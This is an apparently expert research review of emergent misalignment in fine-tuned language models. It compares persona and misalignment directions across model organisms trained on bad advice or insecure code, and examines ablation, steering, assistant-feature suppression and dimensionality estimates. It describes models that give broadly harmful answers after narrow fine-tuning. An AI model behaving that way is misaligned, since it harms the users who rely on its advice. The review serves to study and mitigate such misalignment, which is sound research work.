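The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment. Replacing them reduced it more than replacing random heads from the same layers, and the number of coherent answers rose slightly. But 59% of the medical organism's misalignment remained, as did about a quarter of the misalignment in the other two. The five heads also reproduced the smallest share of the shift in the medical organism, which makes sense if more of its misalignment comes from elsewhere, though three organisms tested on nine prompts can't establish that pattern.

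The shared heads are partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the three shared heads between model organisms and measured the preference for fixed misaligned answers over aligned ones. The transplanted heads recovered 59% to 119% of the effect of the organism's own heads.

The heads sit in different layers, so a projection at layer 19 alone would not remove what the two heads in layer 21 write later. Haseeb and Tahir did not combine head replacement with ablation, so how much misalignment the heads would restore is unknown.

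A head could rank highly because of content or style, which Haseeb and Tahir's direction may also encode. The direction doesn't encode only style, since steering along it raised misalignment from 30 to 48 of 80 answers in the sports organism. A high rank also doesn't mean that fine-tuning changed the head itself. The head's output may differ because earlier layers now give it different inputs, and the experiment can't identify which weight changes are responsible.

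## Why different training data give different directions

Haseeb and Tahir ranked the 368 attention heads before layer 23 in each of their three organisms. Any two organisms shared seven of their top ten heads, and the correlations between their full rankings ranged from 0.46 to 0.60. But all three organisms were trained on bad advice, and researchers disagree about whether models trained on other material, such as insecure code, share a misalignment direction with them.

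The difference between directions affects how much misalignment an ablation leaves behind. Projecting out one direction leaves 1 − c² of another's squared length, where c is the cosine of the angle between them, so a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% and a cosine of 0.2 leaves 96%. Ablating a direction taken from another model can therefore leave misalignment that ablating the model's own direction would have removed.

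### Agreement among models trained on bad advice

Soligo and colleagues extracted mean-difference directions from model organisms trained on different datasets. Nadaf reports that the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Soligo and colleagues also removed one organism's direction from two others, which had different training data and LoRA set-ups. This left 10% of the misalignment in one and 22% in the other.

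All of these organisms started from the same released model. Their directions may agree because fine-tuning changed the same existing features each time. Models with different origins might agree less.

Nadaf compared three published organisms, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, using a different measure, the size and direction of the shift that fine-tuning caused in each one's activations. After subtracting a component common to the shifts, Nadaf got a sharing index of 0.90, with values between 0.84 and 0.94 across 24 layers. Because the subtraction itself leaves some correlation, Nadaf also put matched random adapters through the same procedure. They scored 0.11, which is a stricter baseline than the score of about 0.014 expected for two random directions.

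The agreement extends to behaviour, at least for one pair of datasets. Nadaf measured how much higher a model's log-probability was for fixed misaligned answers than for fixed aligned ones. Training on financial advice raised this difference by 51 nats (units of natural logarithm) on medical questions, while training on medical advice raised it by only 11 nats on financial questions. The sports model had too few usable questions for the same test.

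*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) covered more kinds of data. It trained LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and computed a direction from each model's harmful and harmless answers to the same 350 questions. The medical, financial and sports directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with each other. The directions from legal and security advice had a cosine of 0.81 with each other and 0.70 to 0.72 with the medical direction.

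Weckauff and colleagues' sixth dataset was insecure code. They trained a classifier on each model's activations to recognise harmful answers, then tested it on the other five models. The classifiers beat chance in all 30 combinations, including those with the insecure-code model. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a classifier can beat chance with only a small overlap. If all six models misbehave mostly on the same sensitive questions, the classifiers could also succeed by recognising the topic, and the shared topics would raise the cosines too.

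Even within one model, the direction depends on which behaviour the researchers contrast. Weckauff and colleagues computed a second direction from answers in which a model described itself as aligned or misaligned. In every model, this direction was nearly at right angles to the harmful-answer direction. The cosine between two models' self-description directions ranged from 0.89 for the models trained on legal and security advice to 0.13 for those trained on financial advice and insecure code.

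### Where insecure code departs from the pattern

Li and colleagues found much less agreement between models trained on advice and models trained on code. They fully fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and compared the directions at every layer. The last column of the table, calculated from their mean cosines, gives the share of one direction's squared length that would remain after projecting out the other.

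| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers | Left after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 41% |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 | 97% |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 | 99.8% |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 36% |
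| Qwen | Medical advice and the same content as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 | 79% |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 | 99% |

The medical and financial directions are about as similar here as in the LoRA models of Weckauff and colleagues, so full fine-tuning doesn't prevent convergence. The medical and insecure-code directions are essentially unrelated.

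This fits the ablation mentioned earlier, in which removing the insecure-code direction from the medical Olmo organism raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%. With 400 answers, misaligned answers would increase from about 18 to 61, which is far too large a change to be due to chance.

The projection removed at most about 1% of the medical direction's squared length, so the rise must have another cause. The ablation may have worked like steering. The insecure-code direction points from aligned answers towards misaligned ones, so if the medical organism's activations averaged −3 along it, setting that component to zero would move them three units towards the misaligned end. Measuring the average component before the ablation would test this. Alternatively, the ablation may have disturbed the network more generally, which could be tested by ablating a random direction at the same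 layer.

Drake and Eberstadt made a similar swap in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating the insecure-code direction in their medical organism did not remove the misbehaviour, although ablating the organism's own direction had roughly halved it. The other study used Olmo, so the failure of the insecure-code direction isn't specific to one model family.

### Raw and whitened cosines

Li and colleagues calculate their cosines from raw activations. These cosines can overstate similarity because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Two otherwise unrelated changes may both include a large movement along the same high-variance direction, which makes their cosine high.

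A whitened cosine corrects for this by first rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the axes are uncorrelated. Take two directions, u = (2, 1) and v = (2, −1). Their raw cosine is

(2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 3/5 = 0.6

Dividing each entry by the standard deviation of its axis turns u into (1, 1) and v into (1, −1), which have a cosine of zero. The apparent similarity came entirely from the first axis, where typical changes are large.

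Real activations have correlated entries, so the general formula uses their covariance matrix Σ:

cos_w(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √((uᵀΣ⁻¹u)(vᵀΣ⁻¹v))

Drake and Eberstadt calculated whitened cosines for directions from four datasets:

| Training data compared | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code and medical advice | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial advice | 0.12 |
| Insecure code and sports advice | 0.11 |
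| Medical and sports advice | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports advice | 0.04 |
| Insecure code and financial advice | 0.03 |

All six values are above the level found for directions unrelated to emergent misalignment, but five are small. The cosine between the financial and sports advice directions was 0.57 before whitening, which removed nearly all of that similarity.

Repeating the same training with a different random seed changes the direction somewhat, so a whitened cosine of 1 isn't a realistic standard for comparing datasets. Drake and Eberstadt retrained the insecure-code organism several times and found cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 between its directions. If seeds add independent variation of this size to every dataset's direction, dividing by about 0.8 corrects for it. The value for code and medical advice then rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the largest of the other five values rises from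 0.12 to 0.15. Variation between seeds therefore can't account for the low values, although Drake and Eberstadt measured it only for insecure code.

The exact order of the weak pairs means little, because the cosine for code and medical advice alone ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 depending on which insecure-code run supplied the direction. The code direction also came from a LoRA model, while the other three came from full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt argue that this difference did not create the pattern, because the closest pair combines the two methods, while the directions for financial and sports advice, both from full fine-tuning, are nearly unrelated.

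They also measured the persona direction in the instruction-tuned Qwen model and in the base model it was built from. The raw cosine between the two directions was about 0.80, similar to the values that Soligo and colleagues found between organisms, but the whitened cosine was only 0.31. The convergence that Soligo and colleagues reported might shrink as much under whitening, but their raw cosines aren't enough to tell.

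The raw cosine still matters for ablation, even when the whitened cosine is low, because an ordinary projection acts on the raw activations. With a raw cosine of 0.57, projecting out the financial direction would remove 32% of the sports direction's squared length. The low whitened cosine suggests that the removed part has little to do with misalignment in particular. But a high-variance direction can still affect behaviour, so a low whitened cosine doesn't prove that the ablation would fail.

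### How far data and metric reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in training data. Nadaf's three model organisms were trained on bad advice, as were those of Haseeb and Tahir. Researchers who compare such organisms find that they converge. The clearest failures appear when one of the models was trained on code.

Data in these two groups differ in content and format. To separate these factors, Li and colleagues changed the format of datasets but kept their content. In the aesthetic-preferences data, for example, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant praises out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence.

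Changing the format of the training data altered the medical direction more than changing the subject from harmful medicine to odd taste in music. The medical direction had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from aesthetic preferences, but only 0.46 with the direction from the same medical content rewritten as code. Data in code format also produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the same content in advice format.

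The similarity of 0.80 is some evidence against the idea that convergence reflects a shared malicious persona, since liking bad recorder music is harmless. But both models give misaligned answers in ordinary prose, which may be enough to make their mean-difference directions similar.

A related problem may affect directions from code-trained models. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code, only 26% of its answers to non-programming questions were prose in their plain-text format. If the aligned answers of such a model contain more code than the misaligned ones, subtracting the averages gives a direction that partly separates prose from code. Restricting both averages to prose answers would reduce this problem.

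Behavioural results also suggest that the kind of task matters more than the topic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on bad answers from one topic and one kind of task, such as tutoring or critique. Misalignment usually carried over well to other topics but was strongest when the test used the same kind of task. For instance, a model trained on bad tutoring misbehaved more on tutoring questions in other subjects than a model trained on bad critiques did.

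In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower effect that may help explain this. They trained models on acceptable answers, such as advice to researchers to preserve and share their data. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data, where it was inappropriate, and misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The two kinds of question produced similar activations before training, and fine-tuning shifted both sets of activations in similar ways. If emergent misalignment works the same way, fine-tuning would shift the activations for advice questions and coding requests differently, because the model already represents them differently before training.

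But format can't be the whole explanation. In Drake and Eberstadt's whitened comparison, insecure code and medical advice are the closest pair, even though their formats differ. Financial and sports advice are almost unrelated, despite having the same format. Nadaf also found that persona subspaces for medicine, finance, sports and code overlap in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning.

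The choice of metric explains part of the remaining conflict. Medical and financial advice had a raw cosine of 0.77 in Li and colleagues' study and a whitened cosine of 0.12 in Drake and Eberstadt's, and whitening can produce such a drop. It can also raise a cosine. With the same standard deviations of 2 and 1, the directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have a raw cosine of zero and a whitened cosine of 0.6. In the raw cosine, their opposition along the high-variance axis cancels their agreement along the other axis. If code and prose differ along a high-variance axis, that difference could similarly hide a component shared by insecure code and medical advice.

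That would reconcile the −0.04 with the 0.27, but it's only a possibility. The two studies also used different base models and trained their insecure-code organisms with different methods. Calculating both kinds of cosine on one set of organisms would show how much of the conflict comes from the metric.

### A study of Llama steering vectors

In a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Other researchers had trained four of these models, one on finance, one on sports and two on different versions of medical advice. Hunter had trained the other two, one on helpful answers full of profanity and one on malicious data.

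The two medical vectors had a cosine of 0.853, even though different groups had trained the models. The finance and sports vectors had a cosine of 0.746. The medical vector had cosines of −0.235 with the profanity vector and −0.081 with the malicious vector. When Hunter projected vectors from the medical group onto the space spanned by Hunter's own two vectors, the projection had a length of 0.236. Squaring this length gives the headline figure of 5.6% shared variance.

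Hunter concludes that emergent misalignment has several independent mechanisms. That conclusion is too strong for the design, because Hunter's own two models differed from the rest in both training procedure and data, and either difference could have made their vectors differ from the others. Hunter also took each vector from the layer where it worked best, and those layers varied slightly, so a low cosine between vectors from different layers may partly reflect the difference in layer. Apart from the repeated medical model, each condition had a single training run. The draft is also inconsistent, since Hunter describes a dominant shared component in the introduction but rejects one in the results.

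The transfer results are harder to interpret because they are asymmetric. Hunter's vectors were 57 to 64% effective on models from the group that trained the finance, sports and first medical models, while that group's vectors were only 12 to 15% effective on Hunter's. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain the difference. The receiving models may differ in how easily any added vector disturbs them. Hunter used aligned models as controls, but adding random vectors of the same size would test this explanation better.

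### Using one direction on an unfamiliar model

A direction taken from another model is most likely to work when both models share a base model and were trained on similar data in a similar format. In the transfers that Soligo and colleagues tested, removing the direction left 10% and 22% of the misalignment. Someone examining an unfamiliar model may not know what data it was trained on, and removing a direction derived from the wrong kind of data can have no effect or make the model worse.

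Moving a direction to a different model family adds another problem, because the two activation spaces have different axes and often different sizes. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* tests a linear map between the two spaces. Both models process the same 115 prompts, and a regression finds a matrix W that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's. Multiplying the source direction by W gives a direction in the target model's activation space.

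That study counts how many answers to non-coding questions contain code or mention insecure programming. Its own-direction results, given earlier, use the same count, so they too measure spillover from the training data rather than misalignment as a judge would score it. Six of the 12 transfers between model families reduced this spillover substantially. Subtracting a direction mapped from Gemma cut Qwen's count from 70 to 27, while subtracting Qwen's own direction cut it to 32.

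The controls weaken this evidence for a universal direction. In every successful transfer, random directions, or directions at right angles to the mapped one, reduced spillover about as much as the mapped direction did. For the models' own directions, the controls had much smaller effects in three of the four families. The mapped directions may have worked only because the target models were easy to disturb. A fall in misalignment after borrowing a direction is therefore weak evidence for a shared direction unless it is compared with the effect of a random direction of the same size.

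A failed transfer is also weak evidence about residual misalignment. If removing a direction taken from another model doesn't change the rate of misalignment, the model might still depend heavily on a single direction of its own. Only misalignment that remains after removing the model's own direction suggests that other directions or later layers are involved.

Finding that direction requires misaligned answers, which may be scarce. Drake and Eberstadt used between 38 and 177 for each dataset. A model that misbehaves 3.4% of the time, like their insecure-code LoRA model, would need to give about 1,100 answers to produce 38 misaligned ones. One of their insecure-code training runs produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction.

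## Helpful-assistant features that ablation does not restore

Ablation can only remove a component from an activation. Fine-tuning on harmful data may also weaken features that kept the original model well behaved, and ablating the persona direction doesn't restore them. This loss could cause some of the residual misalignment.

### Features that weaken during fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for the features behind its misalignment, but left out any that fine-tuning had weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) covers the weakened features. OpenAI used the same sparse autoencoder and again ranked features by the change in their average activation on a small set of open-ended prompts, but kept the 1,000 whose activation fell most.

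OpenAI then steered the misaligned models towards each of these features in turn, at every token. The added vector was always 0.4 times as long as a typical activation at that layer.

Several features re-aligned the models, most effectively the one whose activation had fallen furthest. Adding it brought both the misalignment and incoherence scores below 1% in every misaligned model. The others all made the models less coherent, so their effects are harder to interpret.

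Seven of the ten strongest features relate to answering questions or giving advice. One tracks explanatory writing like that in consumer guides, two track answers in question-and-answer text, and four track kinds of advice. The other three respond to sad news, quotations in official announcements, and legal or financial documents. Apart from the top feature, the size of a feature's fall did not predict its effectiveness, since the ten include features ranked 505th, 860th and 950th. Because one of them ranked so close to the cut-off of 1,000, features beyond it may work too.

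OpenAI calls the top feature the "assistant persona" feature. In chats, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active feature. It is slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in the user's message. GPT-5 described answers steered towards the feature as clear, neutral and practical, and answers steered away from it as creative, abstract and whimsical.

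Without this assistant feature, the model gives whimsical answers, which suggests that losing it doesn't make the model malicious. OpenAI subtracted the re-aligning features from the original GPT-4o, and many of them caused only limited misalignment. The toxic persona feature and others like it could cause misalignment when added and reduce it when subtracted. OpenAI therefore describes the bad persona features as actively driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it.

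Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in open models. They compared models trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, so that features tracking only the subject would cancel out. Most of the 200 features that fell furthest had no obvious connection with alignment, but some tracked refusals, crisis support, empathy or the assistant's identity. Raising just one such feature removed most of the misalignment from the medical organisms:

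| Model | Feature raised | Misalignment rate | Surviving fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims about the assistant's role | 22.92% → 1.67% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety and consent warnings | 20.74% → 2.50% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% → 1.25% | 5% |

The effect also appeared in the legal and security organisms in most cases, although the security organisms were harder to re-align. Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 random features, but only to test whether doing so would make aligned models misbehave. That control can't show whether raising an arbitrary feature would also have suppressed misalignment.

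Neither study shows that the fall in these features caused the misbehaviour. Adding a fixed amount to a feature may raise it far above its original level, and a very strong assistant feature might suppress misalignment whatever its cause. Restoring the feature only to its level before fine-tuning would be a fairer test.

### What projection does to a deficit

Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions, with a bad persona direction v = (1, 0) and an assistant direction u = (0, 1). The original model's activation is (0, 5), and fine-tuning changes it to (3, 2). Projecting out v gives (0, 2), which removes the bad component but leaves the assistant component at 2 instead of its original 5.

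The same holds for any activation h, because

(h − (h·v)v)·u = h·u − (h·v)(v·u)

and the last term is zero when u and v are at right angles. If they point partly in opposite directions, v·u is negative and the projection restores a little of the assistant component. With a cosine of −0.2 and a bad component of 3, it restores 0.6.

Ablating a mean-difference direction can leave most of the deficit in place, even when the direction includes it. In the example, fine-tuning moves the activation from (0, 5) to (3, 2), a shift of (3, −3), which lies along the unit vector w = (1, −1)/√2. Projecting w out of (3, 2) gives (2.5, 2.5), still far from (0, 5). Fine-tuning raised the component along w from about −3.5 to 0.7, and ablation lowers it only to zero, which undoes a sixth of the shift. Steering by the right amount can repair the deficit, since subtracting about 4.2w would restore the original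 activation completely.

*Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an "Evil" persona vector and a second vector for social valence, roughly how good or bad a trait is. Surprisingly, ablating these vectors raised misalignment rates above 40%, while amplifying them lowered the rates below 3%. This may be because activations normally have a negative component along the evil direction, which restrains misalignment. If so, ablation removes that restraint and amplification strengthens it.

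### Persona-model collapse

Fine-tuning might also do more general damage. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Projecting out a direction would not restore distinctions that the model has lost.

They tested the idea by having models play 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character rated 30 statements from a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per statement. Write μ for a character's mean rating of a statement and σ for the standard deviation of its ten ratings. The two measures are

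S = the standard deviation of μ across characters, averaged over statements

R = 1 / (the average σ over all characters and statements)

Susceptibility, S, is high when the characters' average answers differ. Robustness, R, is high when a character gives the same answers each time.

Across GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, training on insecure code raised S by 70% on average and lowered R by 75%. Training on secure code lowered R by 60%, so fine-tuning on code in general caused much of the instability. In an earlier version of the paper, Costa and Vicente tested DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of one of the Qwen models and reported a 55% rise in S and a 65% fall in R.

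Costa and Vicente interpret a rise in S as a loss of nuance, although it means that the characters differ more, which seems like the opposite of collapse. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its ratings, compared with 19% originally and 48% after training on secure code. If two characters' answers change from 2 and 3 to 0 and 5, S rises even though the portrayals have become cruder. S alone can't distinguish cruder portrayals from more sharply defined ones.

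The effect on S is also much smaller for the kind of data used in most ablation experiments. Training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice raised S by only 4 to 16% in two Qwen models, and several of these increases were small compared with their standard errors. The same training lowered R by 38 to 47%, but training on good medical advice also lowered it by 26%.

Costa and Vicente found no detectable loss of general knowledge in any of the four main models, and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions perfectly. But S and R describe only the model's ratings. Its internal representations of the characters could be intact while a later layer pushes every rating towards an extreme.

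Costa and Vicente therefore also examined activations in Qwen3-235B, using prompts for 1,000 characters. They calculated the participation ratio, which estimates the number of effective dimensions from how evenly the variance is spread. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, and this drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code model's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was only half a percentage point.

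Adding the same vector to every character's activation leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so a uniform shift towards a villain can't explain the fall in that ratio. General damage to the model might explain it, because its average coherence score on open-ended questions dropped from 98.8 to 51.2 after training on insecure code and to 45.6 after training on secure code. Each condition also had only one training run.

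Other measurements fit poorly with a general collapse. Aneja and colleagues found that the arrangement of personality-trait directions stayed highly stable after harmful fine-tuning. In exploratory measurements on several families of open models, the participation ratio even rose after every fine-tune, including harmless ones. Fine-tuning moved most characters in those models in a common direction, but often moved the assistant further than the rest, and the gap was larger in more misaligned models. That fits a loss specific to the assistant, although each family had only three to five fine-tuned models.

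Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, also argue that the assistant's character becomes unstable. They asked each misaligned model "Who are you?" 100 times, and most gave varied and often inaccurate answers. They also trained two open models on randomly assigned labels to say which of two summaries they had written, and this made misalignment worse. Training on random labels could do general harm, so a useful control would be to train on random labels for a task unrelated to identity.

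A confused identity doesn't seem to be necessary for misalignment. GPT-4.1 usually still identified itself correctly after Tagade and colleagues trained it on insecure code, and Weckauff and colleagues found models that gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

### One change or two

The strengthening of the toxic persona and the weakening of the assistant persona may be a single change. Sparse autoencoder features usually can't have negative activations, so a single axis running from the assistant persona to the toxic one could appear as two features, one rising as the other falls. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing its default one. If the assistant and toxic persona features were opposite ends of one axis, the cosine between their directions would be close to −1, but OpenAI doesn't report this cosine.

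The steering results fit this reading fairly well. In GPT-4o trained on insecure code, lowering the toxic persona feature almost eliminated misalignment, and so did raising the assistant feature. If the two changes caused misalignment independently, correcting only one should leave some misalignment. But the same result could occur if misalignment required both changes together, or if either correction was strong enough to compensate for the other change.

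The asymmetry that OpenAI found is evidence for two changes, because lowering one end of a single axis should have the same effect as raising the other. The evidence isn't decisive, since subtracting a feature at tokens where it is inactive produces activations that the model rarely encounters. The result may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when fine-tuning weakens the feature.

Drake and Eberstadt provide more direct evidence. They used the difference between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its base model, the version before instruction training, as an axis for general alignment. Fine-tuning the instruct model on code moved it mostly back towards the base model (cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 with this axis). This happened with both insecure and secure code, and with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Only LoRA training on insecure code also moved the model towards the bad persona, and only that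 version became broadly misaligned. The bad-persona axis was almost at right angles to the alignment axis.

Drifting back towards the base model is therefore not enough to cause misalignment. But the drift could still make a bad persona easier to express, because the axis includes everything instruction training changed and so is a poor substitute for the assistant feature. The protection against misalignment can't come only from safety training, since Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version after fine-tuning on bad advice.

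Intervening on both directions in one organism would separate the two readings. Researchers would first ablate the persona direction v and then restore only the part of the assistant direction u at right angles to it:

u⊥ = u − (u·v)v

The persona direction v and the assistant direction may overlap, as Nadaf found for a persona subspace and an assistant direction, so the test should use u⊥, the part of the assistant direction orthogonal to v. It should set the component along u⊥ to its average in the original model on the same prompts. If fine-tuning made only one change, ablating v would leave little deficit along u⊥, and restoring that component would barely affect the residual misalignment. If fine-tuning also weakened the assistant features separately, restoring the component should reduce the residual misalignment more than the same procedure on a random direction.

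*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that would suit this experiment. It is called activation capping, although it sets a minimum:

h ← h + max(0, τ − h·u)u

Here u is a unit vector for the assistant direction and τ is the minimum. The method leaves activations already above τ unchanged, so it doesn't strengthen the assistant where nothing is missing. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 responses, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. They had to apply the method at several layers at once to get a useful effect. The experiment would replace u with u⊥, rescaled to unit length.

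Researchers could also run the test in reverse by lowering the component along u⊥ in the original model to the organism's level. If this caused no misalignment but made the model easier to steer towards the bad persona, the assistant feature would be a safeguard against misalignment and not a separate cause of it.

Costa and Vicente propose a different test for collapse, which is to train a model on harmful data while penalising changes in its role-played questionnaire answers. If the assistant still became misaligned while the other characters stayed distinct and consistent, persona-model collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

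## How many dimensions carry the misalignment

Ablating a persona direction and restoring an assistant direction would correct two dimensions of an organism's activations, but misalignment may involve more. Published estimates range from one dimension to ten or more, largely because researchers have measured different things, some in the activations and some in the weights.

### Variance in the activations

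One way to estimate the number of dimensions is to find how few directions account for most of the variation in a misaligned model's activations. Gulati and Raval (2026) did this in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* with Gemma-3-4B, an open model that takes images and text. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 face photographs paired with questions and racially stereotyped answers, and it then gave misaligned answers about unrelated pictures.

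They collected the misaligned model's activations at the final token, one row per prompt, in a matrix H, and computed its singular value decomposition. This produces a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the activations' total squared length lies along each. The amount along direction i is the square of its singular value σᵢ, so the first k directions out of r hold the share

ρ(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

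The top 10 directions held 60 to 70% of the total. Gulati and Raval chose 10 because the curve of ρ(k) bends at about that number and each later direction added little. They conclude that the misalignment lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

That doesn't follow from the decomposition alone. H contains everything the model represents about the prompts, including their subject and wording, and fine-tuning changed only some of it. Any model's activations vary more along some directions than others, so the top 10 directions of the original Gemma might hold a similar share. Gulati and Raval recorded the original model's activations on the same prompts, so they could have measured the effect of fine-tuning more directly by decomposing the differences between the two models' activations.

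Their equation also doesn't subtract the average activation. If they applied it as written, the first direction may be little more than that average. For example, if the average activation has a squared length of 100 and individual activations vary around it with a total variance of 25, the average accounts for 80% of the combined 125, regardless of what the model has learned.

Even a correct measure of variance wouldn't show how much a direction affects behaviour. Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along a direction for the subject of the question and 1 along a direction for malice. The subject direction holds 90% of the variance, but projecting it out would not change the malice. Gulati and Raval tested one direction causally, by subtracting the average difference between the misaligned and original models' activations. At best, this lowered the judge's average misalignment score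 from 70.7 to 50.4 out of 100. They did not ablate the top 10 directions, so their experiment doesn't show whether those directions carry the rest of the misalignment.

### Turning variances into a count

A cut-off such as 60% is arbitrary. The participation ratio gives a count without one. Write λᵢ for the variance along direction i (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Then

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

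The participation ratio is n if n directions have equal variance and 1 if one direction has all the variance. For eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 36 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 42, so the ratio is 10²/42 ≈ 2.38. The ratio is well above 1 even though the first direction has 60% of the variance.

Other reasonable rules give different counts for the same four numbers:

| Way of counting | Result for 6, 2, 1, 1 |
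|---|---|
| Directions needed for half the variance | 1 |
| Total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue (stable rank) | 1.67 |
| Participation ratio | 2.38 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 3 |
| Directions with any variance | 4 |

The share of variance held by the top directions can't be converted into a participation ratio without the full list of eigenvalues. For example, a model's top 10 directions might hold 65% of the variance, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of others. The participation ratio is about 24 if those 10 hold equal shares, but about 3.3 if the first holds 55% and the other nine share 10%. The 60 to 70% figure for Gemma is compatible with either ratio.

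### What four subjects share before fine-tuning

Nadaf instead asked how much the persona directions for different subjects have in common. The measurements come from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training, and cover medicine, finance, sports and code.

The model answers 12 prompts per subject under a neutral instruction. The contrast between a reckless and a careful speaker, described earlier, then gives one difference vector per prompt at each of 24 middle layers, or 288 vectors per subject. Nadaf took the singular value decomposition of these vectors and kept the top four directions as that subject's persona subspace.

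To compare two subspaces, write each as a matrix U with four perpendicular unit vectors as its columns. The overlap is

‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖² / 4

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

The average overlap across the six pairs of subjects was 0.513, about 657 times the chance level. The lowest was 0.479, between medicine and code, and the highest was 0.545, between finance and sports, so code shares much of its subspace with the other subjects. But the average is still far below 1, and projecting one subject's subspace out of another's would leave about half of the second one's squared length.

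Nadaf then pooled the four subspaces (16 directions) and kept the eight directions that best summarise them. This shared core captures between 89% (code) and 94% (sports) of each subject's subspace. Eight directions chosen this way would capture about half of each subspace even if the four had nothing in common. This chance level is much higher than the one for pairwise overlap because Nadaf built the core from the same subspaces that it captures.

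The overlaps also determine a participation ratio for the 16 pooled directions. It would be 4 if the subspaces were identical and 16 if they were all perpendicular. With an average overlap of 0.513, it is

16² / (16 + 12 × 4 × 0.513) ≈ 6.3

The 12 in the denominator is the number of ordered pairs of subjects. The result depends directly on how many directions Nadaf kept per subject, so it is not a reliable estimate of the persona's dimension. With the same overlap, keeping two directions per subject would give 3.15, and keeping eight would give 12.6. Nadaf fixed the ranks of four and eight before running the experiment to make comparisons with other kinds of contrast fair, so the ranks aren't findings about the model.

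The closest evidence is the stable rank of each subject's difference vectors, which was between 2.01 and 2.33. The squared length is therefore fairly concentrated, with 43 to 50% in each subject's leading direction, but a single direction would miss at least half of it.

Some of the shared core reflects writing style. Nadaf built style subspaces in the same way, from contrasts such as formal against casual and terse against florid, and topic subspaces from different framings of the subject. Across subjects, the style subspaces overlapped at 0.801, even more than the persona subspaces, and the topic subspaces overlapped at 0.455. A casual tone probably looks much the same in medicine as in finance, so a high overlap doesn't by itself show that a subspace represents anything like a malicious character.

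The eight-dimensional cores for persona and style overlap at 0.182, far above the 0.0016 expected by chance. Multiplying 0.182 by 8 gives about 1.5, which fits Nadaf's finding that only one or two of the eight correlations between the cores were appreciable. It seems that a reckless speaker also writes a little differently, and that this difference takes up one or two dimensions of the persona core. The persona core overlaps less with the topic core, at 0.097.

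All these dimensions describe how the model represents what it has been told about a speaker. Nadaf acknowledges that a direction can reliably distinguish the two descriptions without affecting any answer, so the extraction can't show how many of the four or eight directions matter for behaviour.

### Curvature in weight space

Nadaf also reports a participation ratio of 3.55 for a persona core, compared with 7.12 for a random one. The 3.55 describes another set of eight directions, which lie in weight space, so it is not the number of persona dimensions in the activations.

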